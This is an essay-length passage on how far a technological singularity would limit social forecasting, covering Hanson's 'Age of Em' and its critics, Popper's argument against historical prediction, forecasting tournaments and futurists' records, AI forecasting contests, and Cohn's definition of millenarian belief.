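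Hanson starts with wages. Good programmers earn a lot today because there are few of them. If a firm can copy one for the price of renting a computer, it will keep adding copies as long as each earns more than its hardware costs, and so will its competitors. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Ems earning this little would be poor, but they wouldn't go hungry, and a beautiful virtual house would cost them almost nothing.

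Employers would copy only the best workers. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. The typical em would be about as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist is today. He expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. Many would be "spurs", copies made at the start of a workday that end or retire by its close. Hanson imagines a plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. Each morning a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job, and only one carried on to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, although counting all the copies, he spent over 99 percent of his existence at work.

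More machines are of limited use without more workers to run them. If factories can produce both, the economy can grow about as fast as factories can duplicate themselves. Hanson estimates that this duplication would take one to three months with today's methods. He gets a similar answer from history. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industry began. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of 67, and another jump of either size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. This historical pattern is only suggestive, because three eras are a small sample.

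Ems would gather in cities because they need to talk to one another. A typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so if a person takes a tenth of a second to react, the em takes a ten-thousandth. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so Hanson takes 15 kilometres as the limit for comfortable virtual reality meetings between ems of that speed. He therefore expects a few huge, dense and hot cities, with cooling pipes filling about half their volume.

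Inequality would take an unfamiliar form. Ems would earn similar wages but differ enormously in speed and lifespan. They would cluster into groups by speed, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and faster groups would have higher status. "One em, one vote" would work badly, presumably because a candidate could copy his supporters before an election. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring.

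Ordinary humans would all have to retire. They would own the capital at first, so as a group they would get rich very quickly, but anyone who had only their ability to work could starve. Hanson advises people in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) to get assets or insurance in advance, since the change could take as little as five years once it began.

He thinks the era might last only a year or two, and says he doesn't know what would follow. Ems running at the typical speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, long enough to develop their own sociology.

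### Which parts of the book depend on human nature?

Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, argued on Econlib (2016) that everything depends on who gets copied, and that no standard theory can predict this. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 percent of Hanson's details wrong. He ranked Hanson among professors of social science at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts.

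Caplan gave his reasons in another Econlib (2016) post. Apart from law and morality, he thinks, only ignorance of how much workers can do stops a selfish employer from enslaving them. With ems, the employer could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death, and seeing what they achieve, and could then hold every later copy to that standard. Neither morality nor law would prevent this, he argues, because most people would not see ems as human. Owners would also choose docile people to copy. Caplan adds in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves save their owners the expense of frightening the others.

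Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did and lowered his estimate of how much of the book was wrong to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviewed the 23 quotations Caplan had picked. He set four aside because Caplan had misread them, disputed a word or declined to judge. Caplan accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, so he judged 63 percent wrong. Six of those rejections followed from the idea that ems would be like robots. Without them, the figure is about 31 percent. Both men were scoring an argument, not a forecast whose outcome was known, so none of these percentages measures accuracy in the usual sense.

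Hanson replied that the most productive workers we know of are not at all robot-like, and that Caplan had cited no research to show otherwise. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He also thinks owning ems would bring little profit when free ems already work for little more than the cost of their hardware. This last reply seems the strongest, but it weakens only the profit motive for slavery, and some people might enslave ems because they like to dominate others. The historical evidence is also less clear than Hanson suggested. He had read up on slavery to answer Caplan, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of his statements were wrong and others open to dispute.

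Caplan's objection undermines Hanson's sociology much more than his economics. If ems were slaves with no will of their own, they would not fall in love, form factions or make excuses, so whole chapters of Hanson's book would no longer apply. But an owner would still compare what an em produces with what its hardware costs, and would still stop adding copies when the two were equal. Caplan disputes some of the economics on other grounds. He thinks zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources would limit growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

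The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts most of what Hanson says about a world of ems but doubts that the ems would stay human for long. In *Book Review* (2016), he points out that engineers could test drugs and adjustments on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. They could give workers a simulated stimulant to keep their minds from wandering, and give employers control over each worker's sense of reward. He expects the result to be very close to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from Land.

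His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the chain a mother drives her child to football. He then replaces the workers with robots, the inventor and the executive with algorithms, the shareholders with automated banks, and the mother with trucks that carry materials to other factories. Each step may raise profits, and the economy is still growing at the end, but it no longer serves any purpose except more growth.

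Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that human traits mostly exist because they were useful. Breaks make people more productive, and a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses. Friendships and office politics help people get things done. Competitive employers would therefore adapt these traits rather than strip them out. This is plausible for the early years, but Hanson doesn't promise that it will hold later. It also relies on his assumption that nobody can edit an em very much. If engineers learned to, they might find something that worked better than friendship, and Hanson gives no reason to think they couldn't.

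Alexander also doubted that ems would come before other kinds of AI. Hanson had assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, partly because researchers he asked reported only 5 to 10 percent of the necessary progress in twenty years. Progress since 2016 has made that assumption look much weaker. If AI not copied from a brain comes first, Hanson can no longer rely on human psychology, which is the basis for his claims about marriage, religion and trust within clans.

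Some of his reasoning would still apply. In his talk he distinguishes what is true of ems from what is true of any robot that can exist as a computer file. Owners could copy any such robot, send it round the world at the speed of light, and drive wages for its kind of work down to the cost of making another. But even the economics depends a little on what the minds are like. He told MIT IDE that machines very unlike us might leave people many jobs that humans still did better, whereas ems are so similar to us that they would replace people in nearly all jobs.

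Musgrave complains that Hanson leaves out too much politics. He values the book as an attempt to apply social science to a future that engineers usually describe on their own, but says its longest discussion of war takes up only two and a half pages. Ems who care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property would have plenty to fight over that they could not easily divide. War, or the threat of it, tends to produce central authorities that can coerce people, but Hanson's account has no proper theory of the state. Making ems peaceful would not solve the problem, because a single predatory em that could copy itself might overrun the rest.

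These disputes are about slavery, productivity, growth and the causes of war, and the critics draw on history and social science to argue them. If many human-like minds compete, sociology would still apply, though it would be a strange sociology. If the competitors are more like Caplan's slaves or Alexander's automated companies, economics and game theory would still apply, but a sociologist would have little to do. Bostrom worried about a similar outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution*. His scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers" begins with people uploading and copying their minds, and he feared that competition might eventually remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the world.

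### Copies that act as one

Hanson's ems remain individuals who trust their clans. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks competition would push them further, into superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at its peak, run a fresh copy for every short task, and delete each one afterwards without objection. It could also try different kinds of education on a million copies and keep only the most successful.

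Deleting copies would also keep them loyal, because each would be deleted before its experiences had time to change its values. The group could then staff an army or a bureaucracy with officials whose values stayed the same. Shulman describes two powers that could each destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals in the attacking power would face a nine-in-ten chance of death, but a superorganism would see the losses as no worse than a day of routine deletions, since it could use the spoils to replace them. Theories of deterrence that rely on the fear of death would fail against it.

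Many people, though perhaps not all, would have to see themselves quite differently for this to work. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. Only a few people with this view would be needed at the start, because their copies could outcompete everyone else's.

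In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Teams share more values than nations do, and families more than species, even though nations would gain a great deal from perfect unity. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one saved copy will innovate less. He thinks ems could get most of the benefits of unity through property, contracts and trade. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

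Hanson's version leaves sociologists clans, firms and disputes to study. In Shulman's, the conflict between sharing and grabbing disappears within each superorganism, as it did for the two agents who cared equally about each other, but remains between superorganisms. The result is something like international relations with no domestic politics. Game theorists could still study it, as Shulman does when he works out how rival superorganisms might police a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams could send only short, public messages, and their members would regularly revert to saved states so that they could not carry secrets home.

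Merging is harder than copying, since it changes how many agents there are. But companies already merge, and when a firm buys the bank that lent it money, the loan drops out of the combined accounts while debt in general keeps its meaning. Since the 1930s, economists have asked why firms have the boundaries they do, and when it pays for a firm to do something itself instead of buying it from outside. They could ask the same questions about minds, which partly answers the puzzle about the borrower and the lender.

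Companies merge slowly enough for courts to keep track of who owes what. If minds merged and split faster than any agreement between them could take effect, nobody would be left to keep a promise or punish a breach, and game theorists could not say who the players were. The no-society argument is most convincing in this version of Vinge's picture. But minds would have to be not just able to merge but willing to keep merging even when that meant losing the benefits of a lasting agreement. Any that chose not to merge could trade with one another.

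### One decision-maker

Whether there would still be a society to study under a singleton, which has nobody to bargain with, depends on what else is in the world. A world government would count as a singleton even if it ruled billions of people, and those people would still marry, gossip, compete for its favour and look for ways round its rules. Historians have written social histories of very repressive states, and sociologists could study life under a singleton if it let them. Shulman thinks a singleton built from copied officials could assign an observer to every resident, and could use this power to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny.

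Sociology would have nothing left to study only if the singleton were one mind and there were no others. That mind would still face scarcity, since energy and matter are limited, and an economist could describe how it should divide them among its aims. But with a single planner there would be no prices, trade or conflict, and game theory would not apply. A forecaster would need to know what the singleton wanted and what physics allows. Vinge suggested that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", with very capable parts, some of them perhaps as clever as we are. If those parts had aims of their own, some problems of loyalty and control might reappear inside it.

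Even that world would have a social history. A single mind that came to rule alone would have started as one among many, and people would have had to build it, pay for it and fail to stop it. Shulman's singleton, for example, begins as a treaty between powers that do not trust each other.

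## How well can social change be forecast without a singularity?

How much a singularity would limit social forecasting depends on how far ahead people can forecast without one. If they can normally forecast forty years ahead, a singularity ten years away would remove three-quarters of that range. If they can forecast only three years ahead, it wouldn't affect their forecasts for another seven years. Philosophers have argued that part of the future is unpredictable however skilled the forecaster is, and researchers have spent several decades testing how well people predict the rest.

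### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the proof from the preface to Popper's 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
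2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the course of history.
4. So no theory of historical development can support predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. "Historicism", Popper's name for the belief that social science should discover the laws of history and predict from them, therefore collapses.

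Popper called the second step decisive. He thought it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also argued formally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. He credited the technique for this argument to the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since you need the concept to state the prediction.

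The wheel suits this argument unusually well, because describing a wheel is most of what it takes to invent one. Forecasters have described other inventions before the means to build them existed. In 1945 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush described a desk machine with something like hypertext and search, two years before anyone had made a transistor. Rejeski and Olson tell this story in *Has Futurism Failed?*, and also quote predictions that Americans made for the Chicago exposition of 1893, including that people would "navigate in the air". People can also predict that research will succeed without knowing what it will find. For decades, chip companies planned for denser chips that they did not yet know how to make.

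So the argument rules out detailed prophecy about new ideas and whatever depends on their details. Popper claimed little more than that. He wrote that his proof allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and that it applied to history only as far as the growth of knowledge influences it. MacIntyre also listed things that stay predictable: people keep to timetables, many rates hold steady from year to year even when nobody can explain them, and everyone faces natural limits.

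Popper's argument does not depend on a singularity. It applied in 1750 as much as it does now, and it does not imply a date after which prediction gets harder. A Singularitarian could answer that it matters more as new knowledge drives a larger share of events, which seems right. But anyone who uses it against sociologists' forecasts must also apply it to predictions of the singularity. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought, and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history works, and only secondarily about the technology.

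Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that Popper's proof would rule out too much. Climatologists forecast the year 2100, and he thought forecasts about advanced AI were harder than theirs but not different in kind. Masrani replies that climatologists rely on universal physical laws, whereas AI forecasters extend trends, and trends stop. His warning about trends is fair, but the two kinds of forecast differ less than he suggests. Climatologists can use physics to predict how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a given path. But the path depends on voters, prices and inventions, so they publish conditional forecasts for several paths, which is the kind of forecasting Popper allowed.

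*The Poverty of Historicism* distinguishes prophecy from "technological prediction". Saying that a typhoon is coming is prophecy, while saying how to build a shelter that will withstand one is technological prediction. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* treats speculation about the singularity as a borderline case, because people would have to build the singularity but expect it to exceed their understanding.

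### Twelve trends in a pandemic year

The most direct test of social scientists as forecasters of social change began in spring 2020. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams just over three years of monthly US data in twelve series, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. Each team chose which series to forecast for every month from May 2020 to April 2021. Halfway through, the organisers released newer data and ran a second tournament, in which 120 teams forecast the remaining six months.

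They scored each forecast by dividing the average size of its errors by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data. A score of 1 means the forecast missed by about as much as the series usually moved in a month. In the first tournament, average scores ranged from 1.04 for the easiest series to 5.92 for the hardest.

The organisers then compared the teams with three methods that involve no social science. One repeated the historical average, another treated the series as a random walk, and the third extended a straight line fitted to past data. In the first tournament, the teams clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve series, which measured how openly people associate careers with men. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of bias. Even against the five best forecasts for each series, the straight line had the smaller error about half the time.

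The first tournament also included 802 members of the public, who saw the same data and did about as well overall as the social scientists. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four series, but the evidence was substantial only for life satisfaction. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition rather than a statistical model, and they did worse than teams that worked from the data. Teams did slightly better if a member had published research on the subject, but more confident teams were no more accurate.

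The pandemic limits what we can conclude. In the first tournament, errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although you would expect forecasts to get worse with distance. The teams had assumed that things would stay roughly as they were in early 2020, but several series jumped and later drifted back towards normal. The results therefore show how social scientists coped with a sudden shock, and they might do better in a quieter year, as the Forecasting Collaborative acknowledges. For the question of a singularity, the shock is arguably the interesting part, since a singularity would be a much larger one. But the tournaments covered attitudes and moods in one country over a single year, so we can't learn much from them about slower changes in families, cities or governments.

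### Which child will do well at school?

Forecasting one person's life is a different problem, and researchers have tested it with unusually good data. The Fragile Families study followed thousands of American children from birth, starting around 2000. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams the records of 4,242 of these families up to the child's ninth year, with 12,942 variables for each family. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave them the actual outcomes for half the families to use in building their models.

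They scored the predictions for families whose answers they had kept back:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everybody)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average scores about 0. The best teams got about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than it would have been with no information about the family, and an R² of 0.05 means it was 2.5 percent smaller. A simple model did nearly as well as the best entries using only the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and one earlier measure related to the outcome.

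The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so it is unlikely that a cleverer method would have found much more in the same data. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, then interviewed 40 families at length to find out where the unpredictability comes from. One possible reason is that surveys from a child's first nine years cannot record later events, such as a neighbour starting to help her with homework when she is eleven.

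*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across the outcomes, partly because some were much rarer than others. For example, 6 percent of families had been evicted, while 23 percent of the children's carers had been in job training.

Whole societies can be more predictable than single families because independent surprises largely cancel out, as they do when demographers estimate next year's marriages. Across 10,000 families, the error in the average would be about a hundredth of the typical error for one family. Events that hit every family at once, such as a recession or a pandemic, do not cancel out, and shocks of this sort made the tournament teams' forecasts fail.

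### Experts on politics

Political events fall somewhere between the two, because a few people often decide them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of such events for almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose ground, hold it or gain at the next election.

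Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only a little better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a formula that always predicted more of the same. Tetlock called experts who fitted events into one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many small ideas "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes explained 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs less than 7 percent. Hedgehogs did even worse in their own fields than outside them, apparently because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory.

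The experts were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads and with nothing at stake. Collins offers this as a partial defence in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, but wonders why they did so badly even on subjects where they should have had a model ready. Later results suggest that effort helps. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence agency paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how one group recruited volunteers from around the world and found several ways to make them more accurate.

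In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study fell towards chance about five years out. If that is the normal horizon for political forecasts, a singularity twenty years away would not shorten it for forecasts made in the next fifteen years. Political forecasting beyond five years would be hopeless with or without a singularity, so its failure would not support the futility thesis, which is that the singularity makes forecasting pointless.

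### The year 2000, as seen from 1967

The longest-range forecasts that anyone has scored are mostly about technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel had eight members, according to the futurist Hines. It judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communications were correct. Albright thinks this is because the underlying components kept getting cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could rely on a long, steady trend.

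In most other fields the world changed less than Kahn and Wiener expected. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noted that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible but that people did not want them. Many shops have since installed self-service tills, so a lenient assessor might call the forecast late, though a strict one would still call it wrong.

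The list was about inventions, so it is only indirect evidence of how well anyone can forecast a society. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period, about both technology and its effects, with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists did no better than anyone else. This suggests that social change is hard to forecast even without what Singularitarians would call a singularity, although Shalizi argues that one had just happened.

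The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of individual futurists, starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and found that all of them had poor records. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 percent, Kurzweil 7 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent, while several others had been too vague to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 percent. Luu based his 7 percent on a list of predictions that one of those admirers had cited as evidence, so the score depends heavily on who grades the predictions.

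His explanation resembles Tetlock's. The futurists who did badly applied a few big ideas to everything and seldom reviewed their mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. The futurists who did well knew a subject in depth. Steve Yegge, for example, who had worked as a programmer at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent.

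These percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were. Caplan, Hanson's critic, scored 100 percent, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Anyone can match that score by predicting only what is nearly certain. Luu also admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, which may have biased the comparison. His grades are good evidence that famous futurists have been unreliable, but weaker evidence about what makes a forecaster reliable.

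### AI as a subject of forecasts, and as a forecaster

Experts have recently made the opposite mistake about AI. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These forecasts concerned what machines can do, and forecasters can start to correct an error that keeps going in the same direction. Still, a Singularitarian can reasonably take the error as a sign that ordinary forecasting breaks down when technology accelerates. Even accurate forecasts of AI capabilities would not be enough to predict social change, as Kokotajlo found with his forecasts from 2021.

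AI systems now make forecasts too. The institute runs a contest called ForecastBench, which scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101, while a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, scored 0.081. The organisers expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In summer 2025 a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in a public forecasting competition.

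Better machine forecasters might extend the horizon. They can read far more than a person and revise thousands of forecasts every day, which should help wherever people overlook information that exists. The Fragile Families results suggest that in some areas there is no such information to find. Most contest questions also resolve within weeks or months, so nobody yet knows how these systems would do over ten years. A machine might partly get round Popper's limit by making our discoveries before we do, but it could not anticipate its own discoveries, and these could shorten the horizon by changing the society it was trying to forecast.

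### What is left when point forecasts are poor

Researchers have published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, but nobody could predict very much with it. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile these facts. Perhaps researchers understand less than they thought. Perhaps prediction is a bad test of understanding, since you can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to say how rich any one person is. Or perhaps researchers' understanding is correct but lacks a theory of why some outcomes are so hard to predict.

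The second answer seems right for a good deal of social science, and decision-makers often need something other than a point forecast anyway. In 1994 San Francisco voters had to decide whether to extend rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. An economist could have told them that if they did, some owners would convert or redevelop their buildings, leaving fewer flats for rent. This conditional forecast would have been useful to voters even though it could not predict how they would vote. They passed the measure. In 2019 the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found that landlords subject to it had reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15 percent.

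Social scientists can also look for mechanisms, the processes that produce a change. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, started from the idea that people sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about authority or purity mostly move conservatives. So the side of an issue that people can more easily defend with widely accepted arguments should slowly gain ground. They asked people which arguments fitted each side and turned the answers into a score, A, between −1 and 1. If y is the share of people who hold an opinion, the forecast for a time t later is

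logit(y later) = logit(y now) + (α + βA) × t

where logit(y) is log(y/(1 − y)), which keeps the forecast between 0 and 100 percent, and α and β come from past data on many issues at once.

They tested the method on 63 opinions by forecasting 2018 using only data up to earlier dates. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

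| Forecast made in | Assuming no change | Extending the past trend | Using the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The method outperformed assuming no change by the most in the earliest forecasts, because events move opinion in all directions while the arguments keep moving it in the same one. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is, since the researchers measured the arguments years after 2010. They then made a forecast for 2020 before the data came out. Across 60 opinions, it was more accurate than assuming no change and as accurate as extending the trend.

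The mechanism forecast opinions only about as well as extending a straight line did, but it also works where there is no past trend to extend. Strimling and colleagues could forecast opinions that pollsters had asked about only once. Nobody has past data on whether a copied mind should be allowed to vote, but researchers could measure today which arguments people accept for and against it. It is less certain that the mechanism would still work after a singularity, since it assumes that voters argue and change their minds roughly as Americans do now.

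When even the mechanisms are in doubt, a planner can prepare for several futures at once. In the late 1960s a group at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell began to write scenarios, plausible stories about the future, without picking one as the forecast. The scenarios made the managers face the possibility that supplies from the Middle East might fail, and the managers found other sources before the embargo of 1973–74. Rejeski and Olson add that persuading the executives was harder than writing the scenarios. Shell is the example almost everybody gives, and nobody seems to have counted the companies that wrote scenarios and were still unprepared, so the method's record is much less clear than that of the forecasting tournaments.

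Finally, some forecasts rest on constraints, which rule out certain outcomes. Everyone who will be twenty or older in the autumn of 2046 is alive now. Without immigration, a country cannot have more thirty-year-olds then than it has ten-year-olds today, whatever its government does. This makes the size of an ageing generation easier to predict than economic output, a contrast that *Using AI to model future societal instability* draws. People who plan pensions and schools can use constraints like this for decades.

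A singularity would probably do the most damage to demographic forecasting. If people could copy minds, a country could gain a million adults within a week, and demographers could no longer forecast twenty years or more ahead. Political forecasters would lose less because they can forecast five years ahead at most.

Farrell thinks social scientists should give up specific forecasts and concentrate on forces and limits. In a Washington Monthly post about *The Age of Em*, he argues that Hanson assumes both that societies evolve under competition and that competition quickly leads them to the most efficient arrangement. Farrell doubts the second assumption. Companies do sometimes come to resemble one another, but he thinks politics and a preference for their own kind explain this at least as much as efficiency does. If evolution proceeds haltingly and in unexpected ways, forecasters cannot work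 out where it will end.

Farrell takes his alternative from the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who thought we could identify the factors that generate a range of options "even if specific prediction continues to elude us". On this view, Hanson's book has much the same value as good science fiction, which also works through the consequences of a trend. Farrell compares it with Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, where owners can reshape and break copied minds, and vast hierarchies of exploitation replace Hanson's markets. The comparison suggests that one factor to study is whether a copied mind can find out that it is enslaved and refuse to work.

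Farrell's proposal is more modest than Hanson's, but it still involves prediction. A range of possible futures is informative only if it excludes some futures, and excluding a future means predicting that it won't happen. Hanson could also reply that his forecast was conditional, and that nobody would have noticed the importance of slavery or editing so clearly if he hadn't committed to details that critics could attack.

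Horner is much harsher in *Googling the Future*. Writing about Kurzweil, he calls social foresight and technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent activities", which at best delude people for a while and at worst waste resources. He thinks the whole enterprise is conceptually and logically flawed, not just limited by poor technique or thin evidence. He also objects on moral grounds, arguing that people who believe the future is already settled will undervalue their own power to shape technology.

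This describes some futurists well. Kurzweil, for example, usually writes that things *will* happen, not that they may. But the forecast by Strimling and colleagues doesn't seem fraudulent, because they published their numbers and their test in advance and could easily have failed it. Horner's logical objection would also have to apply to forecasts of the number of thirty-year-olds in 2046, and it doesn't. Horner still wants people to think about what technology does to them. He would replace forecasts with an ethics of "technology-in-use" and look for ways of dealing with uncertainty that don't depend on claims to know the future. This would still require finding out how people use the technology and what they do when it fails.

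## When is belief in a coming transformation millenarian, and when is it far-sighted?

Horner accuses futurists of deluding people, but a more common charge is that Singularitarians have reinvented religion. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod calls the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will lift the faithful into heaven at the end of the age. Doctorow (2007), in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, thinks the comparison is apt. He argues that people who believe in progress need an end point, as do those who expect the world to get worse until it ends, if only because believers in progress eventually run out of improvements to imagine.

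The charge of millenarianism matters for social forecasting because some believers have abandoned their farm fields to wait for the end of the world. If Singularitarians dismiss the study of society for the same kind of reason, sociologists can ignore them. But someone can have good grounds for expecting an enormous change soon, so we need a way to tell well-founded expectations from millenarian ones.

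### Cohn's five marks

Many scholars start from a definition by the British historian Norman Cohn. At the end of the Second World War he interrogated members of the SS in Vienna, and he came to think that many of the crimes of totalitarian regimes needed a large measure of fanaticism, according to the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements' *Norman Cohn*. His 1957 book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* traced revolutionary prophets in Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth, and he saw similar fantasies in Nazism and Stalinism. The millennium in question is the thousand years for which, in the Book of Revelation, Christ reigns with the resurrected martyrs. Cohn called a movement millenarian if it expected a salvation with five marks:

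- It is collective, so the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is terrestrial, so it happens on this earth and not in heaven.
- It is imminent, which means both soon and sudden.
- It is total, bringing perfection and not just improvement.
- It is miraculous, because supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

Critics disliked Cohn's psychoanalytic explanations of these movements, and he eventually decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena. The definition doesn't depend on those explanations.

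One mark of millenarian belief is that the transformation will happen in this world, and almost everyone who expects a singularity believes this. Broderick wrote in 1998 that science promised to deliver what religions had placed in another world. Even Moravec, who expects some uploaded minds to leave for the stars, expects them to remain in the physical universe.

Fewer people meet Cohn's criterion of imminence. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, reports that most Singularitarians expect the singularity by 2050. Only a minority of transhumanists, the wider group who want to overcome human limits through technology, share that expectation. Cohn also required the transformation to be sudden. A takeoff lasting a few hundred hours would qualify, but the decades-long one that Vinge also considered would not.

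Writers disagree about whether the salvation is collective. Kurzweil expects nearly everybody to benefit. Hughes thinks most Singularitarians expect to be among a lucky, well-connected few who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind. He finds this most explicit in Moravec, who thinks that an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and that this may routinely happen to humans who stay too long on "slow Earth". But Moravec's reason is competition for space, materials and energy, so survival in his future would depend on having the right equipment, regardless of belief.

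Cohn counts a belief as millenarian only if it promises perfection, which excludes many predictions of transformation. Kurzweil's world without poverty, disease or want comes close to meeting that standard. Hanson's future does not, because his ems work twelve hours a day for little more than the cost of their hardware. Someone who simply expects AI to kill everybody is not a millenarian in Cohn's sense either, because Cohn was defining a kind of salvation.

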